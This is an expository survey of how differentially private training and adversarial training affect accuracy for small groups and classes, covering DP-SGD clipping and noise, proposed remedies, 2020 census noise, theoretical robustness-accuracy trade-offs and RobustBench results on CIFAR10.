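The theorems about rare subgroups show that a serious loss is unavoidable only for groups with a handful of records. At moderate ε, they allow a private algorithm to learn about a group with 500 records almost perfectly. Yet when researchers train neural networks with DP-SGD, groups of that size often lose far more accuracy than everyone else. Much of this loss comes from the way DP-SGD limits each record's influence, so better settings or a different algorithm can avoid part of it.

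### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared networks trained with and without DP-SGD, mostly keeping ε below 10. One network learned to recognize gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They tested another network, which estimated age, on 72 subgroups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private version tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and accuracy fell most for the classes on which the ordinary network already did badly.

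The pattern recurred with tweets and wildlife photographs. A network learned to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private networks learned the first set almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped much more on the second set than the ordinary network's did. Training was so slow that the experimenters added an emoji hinting at the answer to most tweets, which made the task somewhat artificial. In the wildlife photographs, the largest class had 20,574 images and the smallest 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones, except for reptiles, which both networks recognized well from relatively few images.

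Their results for a language model trained on Reddit posts, with ε above 10, are less clear. The private model was worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as good for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for users with very small ones. Many users with very small vocabularies wrote mainly in emojis and symbols, which the experimenters had replaced with a single placeholder that was easy to predict.

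The most informative experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. The ordinary network recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. At ε = 6.23, the private network recognized 77% of eights and 98% of twos. When they used only one half of DP-SGD, either clipping or noise, the network recognized 93% of eights, so the large drop required both. The privacy guarantee also requires both, so developers can't omit either one.

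### How clipping overrules a rare example

Suppose a bank trains a model with one parameter, θ, on the records of ten borrowers. At θ = 0, nine records have a gradient of +1 and the tenth has a gradient of −9. The gradients sum to 0, so ordinary training leaves θ unchanged. DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of 1 keeps the first nine gradients as they are and shrinks the tenth to −1. The sum is now +8, so training lowers θ, which improves the model for the first nine borrowers and worsens it for the tenth.

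How far θ moves depends on the loss. Suppose each record has a target, −1 for the nine and 9 for the tenth, and its loss is half the squared distance between θ and the target. These losses produce the gradients above. In ordinary training, θ settles at 0, the average of the ten targets. With clipping, it settles at about −0.89, where nine gradients of +0.11 balance the tenth record's clipped gradient of −1. Clipping therefore lowers the loss on each of the nine records from 0.5 to less than 0.01 and raises the loss on the tenth from 40.5 to 48.9.

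Noise also hurts rare records, because the amount added doesn't depend on how many records push the model in the same direction. In the digit experiment, a batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 eights and 28 twos on average. The clipping threshold was 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. If the clipped gradients from the eights all pointed the same way, their sum would be at most about three times the noise's standard deviation, compared with 35 times for the twos.

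With noise but no clipping, the eights had gradients more than 20 units long, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture was enough to overcome the noise. With clipping but no noise, the eights could still adjust parts of the network that the other digits didn't use. With both clipping and noise, the eights could hardly influence the network.

### Gradients, curvature and large inputs

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, separate the two effects in a formula. They measure a group's "excessive risk", which is how much higher its expected loss is under private training than under ordinary training. Leaving out a smaller clipping term, one training step adds roughly

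$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle g_a,\; g - \bar g\rangle}_{\text{clipping}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,\sigma^2C^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

to the loss of group a. Here g_a is the group's average gradient, and g and ḡ are the average gradients of all records before and after clipping. The trace Tr(H_a) measures how sharply the group's loss curves as the parameters change. In the ten-record example, g is 0 and ḡ is 0.8, so the clipping term is −0.8η for each of the nine and +7.2η for the tenth.

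The noise term is positive even though noise pushes the parameters up as often as down. When a loss curves upward, a push in the wrong direction raises the loss more than an equal push in the right direction lowers it. For a linear classifier that gives an applicant with features x a probability p of repaying, the trace is 2p(1 − p)‖x‖². An applicant with p = 50% contributes about 25 times as much as one with p = 99% and the same ‖x‖. Doubling every feature value quadruples the contribution.

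Noise therefore does the most harm to groups whose members have large feature values or lie close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Large feature values also tend to produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (2021) also links large inputs to unequal losses outside DP-SGD, in a method that trains many models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes.

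Tran and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a group's gradients matter more than its size. Their theorem supports this less strongly. It gives a condition under which clipping must harm one group more than another, but a group with a tenth of the records meets it only if its average gradient is more than 24 times as long as the other group's. Few small groups would meet this condition, and the proof assumes a loss that curves upward everywhere, unlike that of most neural networks. More recently, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analysed a small neural network and traced the unequal losses to clipping, imbalanced data and differences in feature size.

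### When the majority loses more

In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu repeated the digit experiment and found an even larger effect. Accuracy fell by 0.07 on twos and by 0.68 on eights. They then trained simple classifiers on two sets of census records, Adult from the United States and Dutch from the Netherlands, with ε between 2.6 and 3.3. The results didn't consistently favour the larger group:

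| Data | Group | Records | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 |
| Dutch, resampled | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 8.6 |
| Dutch, resampled | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 24.0 |

A group's size and initial accuracy don't determine how much accuracy it loses under differentially private training. In the Adult data, men were the majority and lost more accuracy than women. In the original Dutch data, the groups were the same size, and men again lost more, even though the classifier trained without privacy was more accurate for them. Women lost more only after Xu and colleagues removed two thirds of them from that data.

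In every case, the group that lost more had longer gradients during private training. This fits the clipping mechanism, but it is less useful for prediction than it seems. A model has long gradients on a group it hasn't learned to classify well, so they are partly a result of the failure they are supposed to explain. A bank would also need to know why the group was hard to learn. Possible reasons include scarce records and complicated patterns within the group.

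### Clipping less unevenly

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of a training step. Suppose nine gradients point east with length 1 and one points north with length 9. Their sum points north-east. After each gradient is clipped to length 1, the sum points almost due east. A larger step size can compensate for the lost length, but it can't correct the direction, so the step still neglects the record whose gradient points north.

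Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested the two errors separately on the digits, without noise. The network recognized 99.0% of twos and 93.5% of eights when they changed only the length of each step, but 96.8% of twos and 84.1% of eights when they changed only the direction. They conclude that misdirected steps are the main cause of unequal losses.

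Their remedy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, multiplies almost every gradient by the same factor, C/Z, where Z is an estimate of the longest gradient's length. In the one-parameter example, a factor of 1/9 turns the gradients into nine of +0.11 and one of −1, which still sum to 0, so θ stays where it should. The algorithm clips any gradient longer than Z to length C, which preserves the privacy guarantee. It raises Z when a noisy count indicates that many gradients are too long and lowers Z otherwise, and it needs no group labels.

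Xu and colleagues instead gave each group its own clipping threshold. Their algorithm, DPSGD-F, starts from a base threshold C₀ and privately estimates what share of each group's gradients exceed it. If 60% of a group's gradients are too long, compared with 30% in the whole batch, the group's threshold becomes C₀ × (1 + 60/30), or three times the base. Both remedies helped with the digits, although the amount varied greatly between experiments. The arrows run from ordinary to private training:

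| Experiment | ε | Twos recognized | Eights recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, DP-SGD | 6.23 | 99% → 98% | 97% → 77% |
| Xu and colleagues, DP-SGD, C = 1 | 6.55 | 99.0% → 92.0% | 92.9% → 24.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, DP-SGD, C = 5 | 6.55 | 99.0% → 97.6% | 92.9% → 81.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, DPSGD-F | 6.55 | 99.0% → 96.2% | 92.9% → 88.6% |
| Esipova and colleagues, DP-SGD | 5.90 | 98.0% → 89.0% | 84.3% → 26.3% |
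| Esipova and colleagues, DPSGD-F | 5.90 | 98.0% → 89.5% | 84.3% → 59.3% |
| Esipova and colleagues, DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 5.90 | 98.0% → 92.0% | 84.3% → 65.5% |

DP-SGD recognized 77% of eights in one experiment and about a quarter in two others, although the data and privacy guarantee were nearly the same. Xu and colleagues found that raising the clipping threshold from 1 to 5 recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing ε, even though the noise also rose fivefold. Most of the loss in their first test was therefore due to a badly chosen threshold rather than the privacy guarantee.

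Global scaling also helped when Esipova and colleagues trained a network to recognize gender in celebrity photographs at ε = 2.49. DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 74.0% for people wearing glasses and from 95.8% to 86.5% for everyone else. With global scaling, accuracy fell only to 84.5% and 94.2%, respectively. This reduced the extra loss for people wearing glasses from 6.4 percentage points to 3.6.

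Each remedy has drawbacks. Global scaling shortens everyone's gradients but doesn't reduce the noise. In the one-parameter example, the nine records' combined gradient falls from 9 to 1. This may help explain why the eights still lost 18.8 points with global scaling, compared with 6.0 for the twos. DPSGD-F needs to know the group of every person in the training data, which may be illegal or risky to collect. It also gives weaker protection to groups with higher thresholds, although everyone receives at least the stated guarantee. Tran and colleagues propose a penalty that shrinks the differences between groups in the clipping and noise terms. In their test on bank marketing data, it reduced the extra loss for both groups. However, it slows training, and they leave open how to choose its weights.

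A simpler correction, which gives more weight to groups with fewer records, works only when group size causes the unequal losses. When Xu and colleagues tried it, the digits two and eight each lost about 15 points of accuracy. On the Adult data it made no difference, and men still lost more accuracy than women.

### Tuning the settings for private training

De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the unequal losses come mainly from using settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets at ε = 5. With settings chosen for ordinary training, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap on the income, re-arrest, celebrity photograph and digit datasets, but not on the law exam or employment datasets.

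They then tried up to 384 combinations of settings, including the step size, number of passes through the data and clipping threshold, and chose the combination with the best overall accuracy. This raised private accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but removed the effect of privacy on the gap only in the re-arrest data. On the photographs and digits, where the gap had widened, tuning didn't significantly narrow it. Tuning is therefore worth doing, but a bank can't rely on it to treat groups equally, and the extra trials add to the privacy loss.

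Global scaling also gave inconsistent results. After tuning both methods, Demelius and colleagues found that global scaling produced a smaller accuracy gap than DP-SGD only on the photographs and digits. They still consider it a reasonable alternative because it seldom made results worse.

The results also depend on the fairness measure. In the income data, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. De Oliveira and colleagues had used AUC, which may explain part of the disagreement. Demelius and colleagues also found no consistent effect on approval rates or equalized odds. Groups can also differ in how much a private model leaks about them, and *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that narrows this difference but slightly reduces accuracy.

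### Pre-training on public data

A developer can first train a model on public data without differential privacy, then use DP-SGD only to adapt it to private records. The model already recognizes useful patterns by then, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients, but this doesn't necessarily protect small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from a network pre-trained on public photographs and still found that accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces.

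*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on five datasets, using pre-trained models for all but one. In one task, a network predicted hair colour from about 163,000 celebrity photographs, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. At ε = 0.99, overall accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 93.2%, but a small group lost much more accuracy, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew from 55.6 to 77.0 percentage points.

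The effect of privacy reversed when Hansen and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In the same task, privacy shrank the gap from 51.4 points to 5.6 points, but overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.3%. Privacy narrowed the gap on four of the five datasets, though a narrow gap can mean that the model performs poorly for every group. In US product reviews, privacy also reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.90 to 0.34.

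Hansen and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise acting as regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training records. Earlier researchers had found that this form of group-robust training needs strong regularization to work. If they are right about the noise, a bank could get much of the same benefit from ordinary regularization, without private training.

Larger pre-trained models give more encouraging results. Berrada, De and colleagues reported in 2023 that privately adapted models came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy on four image datasets. On medical images, gaps between demographic groups were no larger for their private classifiers than for non-private ones. This is good evidence that DP-SGD doesn't have to widen gaps when the model starts with suitable features. But those features may be missing for groups or tasks that public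 data represent poorly.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that data on the public web may contain private information. Someone may have posted another person's address or medical history. The guarantee for the second stage of training doesn't protect anyone whose data appear only in the first. A model adapted this way can be differentially private with respect to a hospital's patients and still reproduce a stranger's details from the web.

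Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, avoids this objection because Google used differential privacy throughout its training. The guarantee, with ε at most 2, covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is weaker for details that recur in many sequences. Google says the model is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. This comparison gives a rough idea of the average loss in usefulness from fully private training, but it doesn't show whether the loss is greater for speakers of less common dialects or languages.

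### Noise in the 2020 US Census

Noise can hurt small groups even when nobody trains a model. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the published results of the 2020 census, and governments use such figures to draw electoral districts and distribute money. As with noisy approval rates, an error of the same size distorts a small group's figure more than a large group's. Pujol, McKenna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that decisions based on privacy-protected data can affect some groups disproportionately, and Tran and colleagues note that these decisions may concern critical funds and benefits.

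Corrections to the noisy figures can add a systematic error. Suppose a statistical office adds Laplace noise with an average size of 10 to each count, then replaces negative results with zero. If a village has n members of a minority, the expected published count is

$$n + 5e^{-n/10}.$$

On average, the office reports 5 members of the minority in a village that has none, and about 8 in a village that has 5. A count of 1,000 hardly changes. If the office also forces the local counts to add up to a fixed total, it must offset the people it added to small counts by subtracting from larger ones.

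In 2021, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined data that the Bureau had released to test its system. They found that it systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts, which could bias how districts are drawn in ways that are hard to predict. Their analysis doesn't measure the error in the final results.

In response to data users' comments, the Bureau reduced the noise by raising the total ε from 12.2 in the last trial version to 19.61 in the final redistricting data. This further weakened a formal privacy guarantee that already rules out almost nothing at ε = 8. The Bureau also advised users to combine the smallest areas, because errors in individual blocks partly cancel out when the blocks are added together. Comparisons with older censuses can exaggerate the harm from the noise, since those censuses also contain errors, introduced when the Bureau swapped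 some households' records between places to protect privacy.

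## Does robustness to manipulated inputs cost accuracy?

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy because it stops a classifier from using patterns that an attacker could easily change, whereas private training reduces accuracy by hiding the influence of individual records. For some kinds of data, a theorem shows that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training records. For photographs, the best robust classifiers have come much closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones since 2018, but they still misclassify about a quarter of the altered images in a standard test.

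### One strong feature and many weak ones

The theorem comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In their model, applied here to bank loans, half of the applicants would repay (labeled +1) and half would default (labeled −1). One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true label with probability p, here 95%. Each of 10,000 weak features follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and averages +0.03 among applicants who would repay and −0.03 among those who would default.

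A single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time because their random errors mostly cancel. A bank that cares only about clean accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06. That is far too little to turn a −1 into a +1, so the strong feature is safe. But the attacker can raise all of a future defaulter's weak features by 0.06, which moves their averages from −0.03 to +0.03. Unlike the random errors, these changes all point the same way, so averaging doesn't cancel them. The rule's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

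Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces a version of this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is now simply an error rate, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see why, let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered applicants whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. After the attack, a defaulter whose strong feature is right has the same kind of file as a good borrower whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mistakes such good borrowers for defaulters at rate B, and for the attacked defaulter that answer happens to be correct. By the same reasoning, it is correct at rate A when the strong feature is wrong. If the attacker alters good borrowers' files in the opposite direction, the accuracy under attack is

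$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the first step uses the fact that p is at least one half. With p = 95%, the limits are severe:

| Clean accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, when the weak features are slightly more informative, adversarial training of a simple linear classifier finds exactly this rule. Ordinary training on the same data produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the bank would therefore lose less than five points of clean accuracy and gain about 94 points of robust accuracy, which many banks would consider worthwhile.

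The theorem applies only when the strong feature is imperfect and the attack is large compared with the weak features' signal. If the attacker could move each feature by only 0.01, the averaging rule would still be right 97.7% of the time. The theorem alone therefore can't show whether the conflict arises for photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training did reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR10, and that the loss grew with the permitted change to each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255:

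| Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2 steps | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 steps | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 steps | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images at 8 steps raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On handwritten digits, however, training against mild attacks left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99.3%.

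### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that image data don't look like this model. They searched four datasets for the closest pair of images from different classes. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also how they limited the attacker:

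| Dataset | Permitted attack | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Test images were slightly further still from training images of other classes.

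If whole classes are this far apart, assigning each image to the nearest class gives a perfect classifier. An attacker can move a CIFAR10 photograph at most 0.031 from its own class, which leaves it at least 0.181 from every other class, so the answer stays correct. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such data, because it assumes that classes overlap. In their model, the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and any set of weak feature values could come from either class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

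The measurements support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because samples with many features look separated even when the populations overlap. If a bank drew 60,000 applicants from the 10,000-feature model above, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the permitted attack. The data would easily pass the separation test, although by the theorem no classifier for that population is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results for the whole population. They expect confusingly similar images to be too rare to appear in a test set.

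Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues make a simpler argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Researchers usually choose attacks too small for people to notice, so a person is an accurate and robust classifier.

Even if a perfect classifier exists, a learning algorithm may not find it. The nearest-class rule requires the distance from an image to every possible cat, but a learner has only the cats in its training data. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some training dog than to any training cat, because separation guarantees only a minimum distance between cats and dogs.

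Yang and colleagues found this kind of failure on CIFAR10. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93% on its training images but only 44% on new ones. Its clean accuracy on new images was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on accidental details. On SVHN, this raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered about half of the robust network's lost clean accuracy. Dropout helped less on CIFAR10, where it slightly lowered robust accuracy for two of the robust training methods.

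### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more training records than clean accuracy does, even when a robust classifier exists. In an invented example, a bank sorts records into two classes using 10,000 features. Each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, but the bank doesn't know which class has the higher average for each feature. An attacker can move each feature by 0.5. If the bank knew which class was higher for each feature, it could add up the features with the right signs and would almost never be wrong, even under attack.

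A bank with a single labelled record can use that record's values as the weights of a classifier. This classifier has a clean accuracy above 99.9% but a robust accuracy of almost zero. If the bank averages five records instead, robust accuracy rises to slightly over 50%, and with ten records it rises to more than 99%.

The weights from one record are mostly noise. For an unaltered applicant, the errors from this noise largely cancel out. An attacker moves each feature against its weight, so the errors add up. Averaging more records removes the noise and most of the attacker's power.

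For data of this kind with d features and an attack of size r, Schmidt and colleagues prove that one record can be enough for good clean accuracy, but that robust accuracy needs a number of records of the order of

$$r^2\sqrt{d},$$

leaving aside a logarithmic factor. With many fewer, any algorithm's expected robust error is close to 50%, which is no better than giving everyone the same answer.

The number of records needed for robustness also depends on the data and the type of model. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every feature is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many records to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs only one record. Rounding undoes any small change before it can affect the decision. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step there made classifiers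 nearly as robust to moderately strong attacks as the best known at the time. Ordinary photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding is much less useful for them.

These results explain low robust accuracy, but not why adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues give a mechanism, using data for which some rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose the true score rises by 1 with each unit of feature 1 and doesn't depend on feature 2. Neither feature varies in the training data, so a method that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data gives both a weight of 0. Robust training then adds a correctly labelled record in which both features are 1 higher, so the score is also 1 higher. To fit this record, the method now gives each feature a weight of one half.

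The weight on feature 1 has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on feature 2, which was correct, is now wrong. If feature 2 varies more among new applicants, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for feature 1, the average squared error on unaltered data rises from 1 to 2.5. The added record was accurate, and the error rose because there were too few records to determine both weights. With records that vary in every direction, the method would find the true weights and there would be no loss of accuracy.

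Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR10 shrank as they used more labelled images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of digits, and reduced it when they had many. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

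Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's robust error into two parts. One is its error on unaltered inputs, which a developer can measure only with labelled data. The other is how often an attack changes its answer, which a developer can measure and reduce using any images, labelled or not.

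Robust self-training uses this idea. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label many more, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off completely for linear regression when the labels contain no errors. On CIFAR10, it gave lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training at every labelled-dataset size they tried. When Yang and colleagues used a version without unlabelled images, its clean accuracy was at least 8 points below that of ordinary training, so the additional images seem to matter more than the procedure.

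### The CIFAR10 record since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has made it possible to compare defences on equal terms. It tests submitted networks with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger one. On its main CIFAR10 list, attackers may change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The table gives the network with the highest robust accuracy so far, by year of publication:

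| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1 |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2 |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 25.7 |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 22.2 |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' network. No entry from 2022 beat the record, and the 2024 network was still first in April 2026. The leaderboard covers only submitted networks, so better ones may exist.

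Clean and robust accuracy rose together for six years, which would be surprising if the two were in strict conflict. The gains also fit the explanation that the trade-off comes from limited data. The 2019 record came from training with unlabelled photographs, and the 2023 and 2024 records came from training with 50 million and 300 million synthetic images. But the networks also grew much larger, so the gains can't all be attributed to data.

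An undefended network on the list has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, the clean accuracy lost to robustness fell from 7.6 points in 2018 to 1.1 in 2024. The 2024 figure understates the loss, because the undefended network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. Compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which are close to 100% accurate on CIFAR10, the loss is nearer to 6 points.

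Developers of the best networks still have to choose between clean and robust accuracy. One 2024 entry combines an accurate network with a robust one and reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, which is higher than the undefended network's, but its robust accuracy is 69.7%, four points below the record. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is also wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the leading network has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. These figures are averages across classes, and the loss of accuracy can differ greatly from class to class.

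Robust accuracy also remains an optimistic estimate. A 2021 defence scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record at the time, but its score fell to 64.2% when evaluators also tried images they had altered to fool a different network.

### Limits to scale

The 2024 record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which also asks how far more data and larger networks could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the form

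$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as developers add parameters and images, but E remains however large both become. On this fit, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with synthetic images as good as real ones.

Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast graphics processors available in 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹. Scale alone is not a practical way to close the gap. More efficient training would help, and Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to choose the sizes and beat the previous record with a network less than a third as large. The estimate of 10³⁰ is very uncertain because it extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from one type of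 network on one dataset, and a better training method could change it.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some altered images no longer matched their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to identify the misclassified images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one person who felt confident, gave the original label. They judged 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made, say, a horse look like another animal. The remaining invalid images did not clearly show anything.

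If people would recognize every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the level where the formula predicts networks will stop improving. The agreement is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a very small sample. The raters also misjudged more than a tenth of the same photographs before any attack, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognize from the start. Since the attacks targeted the network, the experiment doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed for them.

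Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Flaws in the test therefore explain some of the errors, but the other 1,902, more than 70% of the total, are on images that the raters could still identify. Most of the remaining gap reflects a real weakness of the network.

The invalid images also weaken both arguments that a perfectly robust classifier exists. They lie within 0.031 of their originals, the same limit that Yang and colleagues considered small compared with the distance between classes. If a change that small can make a horse look like another animal to people, the classes are closer together than the distances between recorded photographs suggest. People also aren't the perfectly robust classifiers that Raghunathan and colleagues assumed, at least for photographs this small. To score 100% on this test, a network would have to label some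 images as horses that most people would see as something else.

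## Does adversarial training widen gaps between groups?

Several experiments have found that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between object classes, such as cats and cars. It can raise average robust accuracy while leaving some kinds of image almost unprotected against attack. Researchers have much less evidence about whether it also widens gaps between groups of people.

### Cats and cars

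Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small neural network on CIFAR10 with and without adversarial training. (A different Xu and colleagues studied private training.) CIFAR10 has the same number of images in every class, so no class is a minority. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
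|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in every class, most of all for cats, and the gap between cars and cats grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. It raised robust accuracy in every class, most of all for cars. The gap in robust accuracy between cars and cats grew to 48.4 points, from a starting point of zero only because the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0% in every class. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with images of house numbers, a larger network and randomized smoothing.

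They describe the differences under ordinary training as negligible, but the ordinarily trained network already misclassified cats about six times as often as cars. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates. The error rate therefore rose by far more percentage points for cats than for cars, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed.

### How robust training moves the boundary

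The gap between groups might widen simply because average accuracy falls. To test this, Xu and colleagues analysed two equally common classes with normally distributed features, one more spread out than the other. In a made-up example with one feature, cars have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and cats have a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks a boundary and labels everything above it a cat.

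The most accurate boundary is at −0.34, where the classifier gets 4.8% of cars and 12.1% of cats wrong. If an attacker can move the feature by 1, they move cars up and cats down, so the classifier has to separate classes that average −1 and +1. Near the old boundary, there are about twice as many altered cars as altered cats. Shifting the boundary slightly towards the cats therefore corrects about two cars for every cat it newly gets wrong. The most robust boundary is at 0.24, where the classifier gets 1.3% of unaltered cars and 18.9% of unaltered cats wrong.

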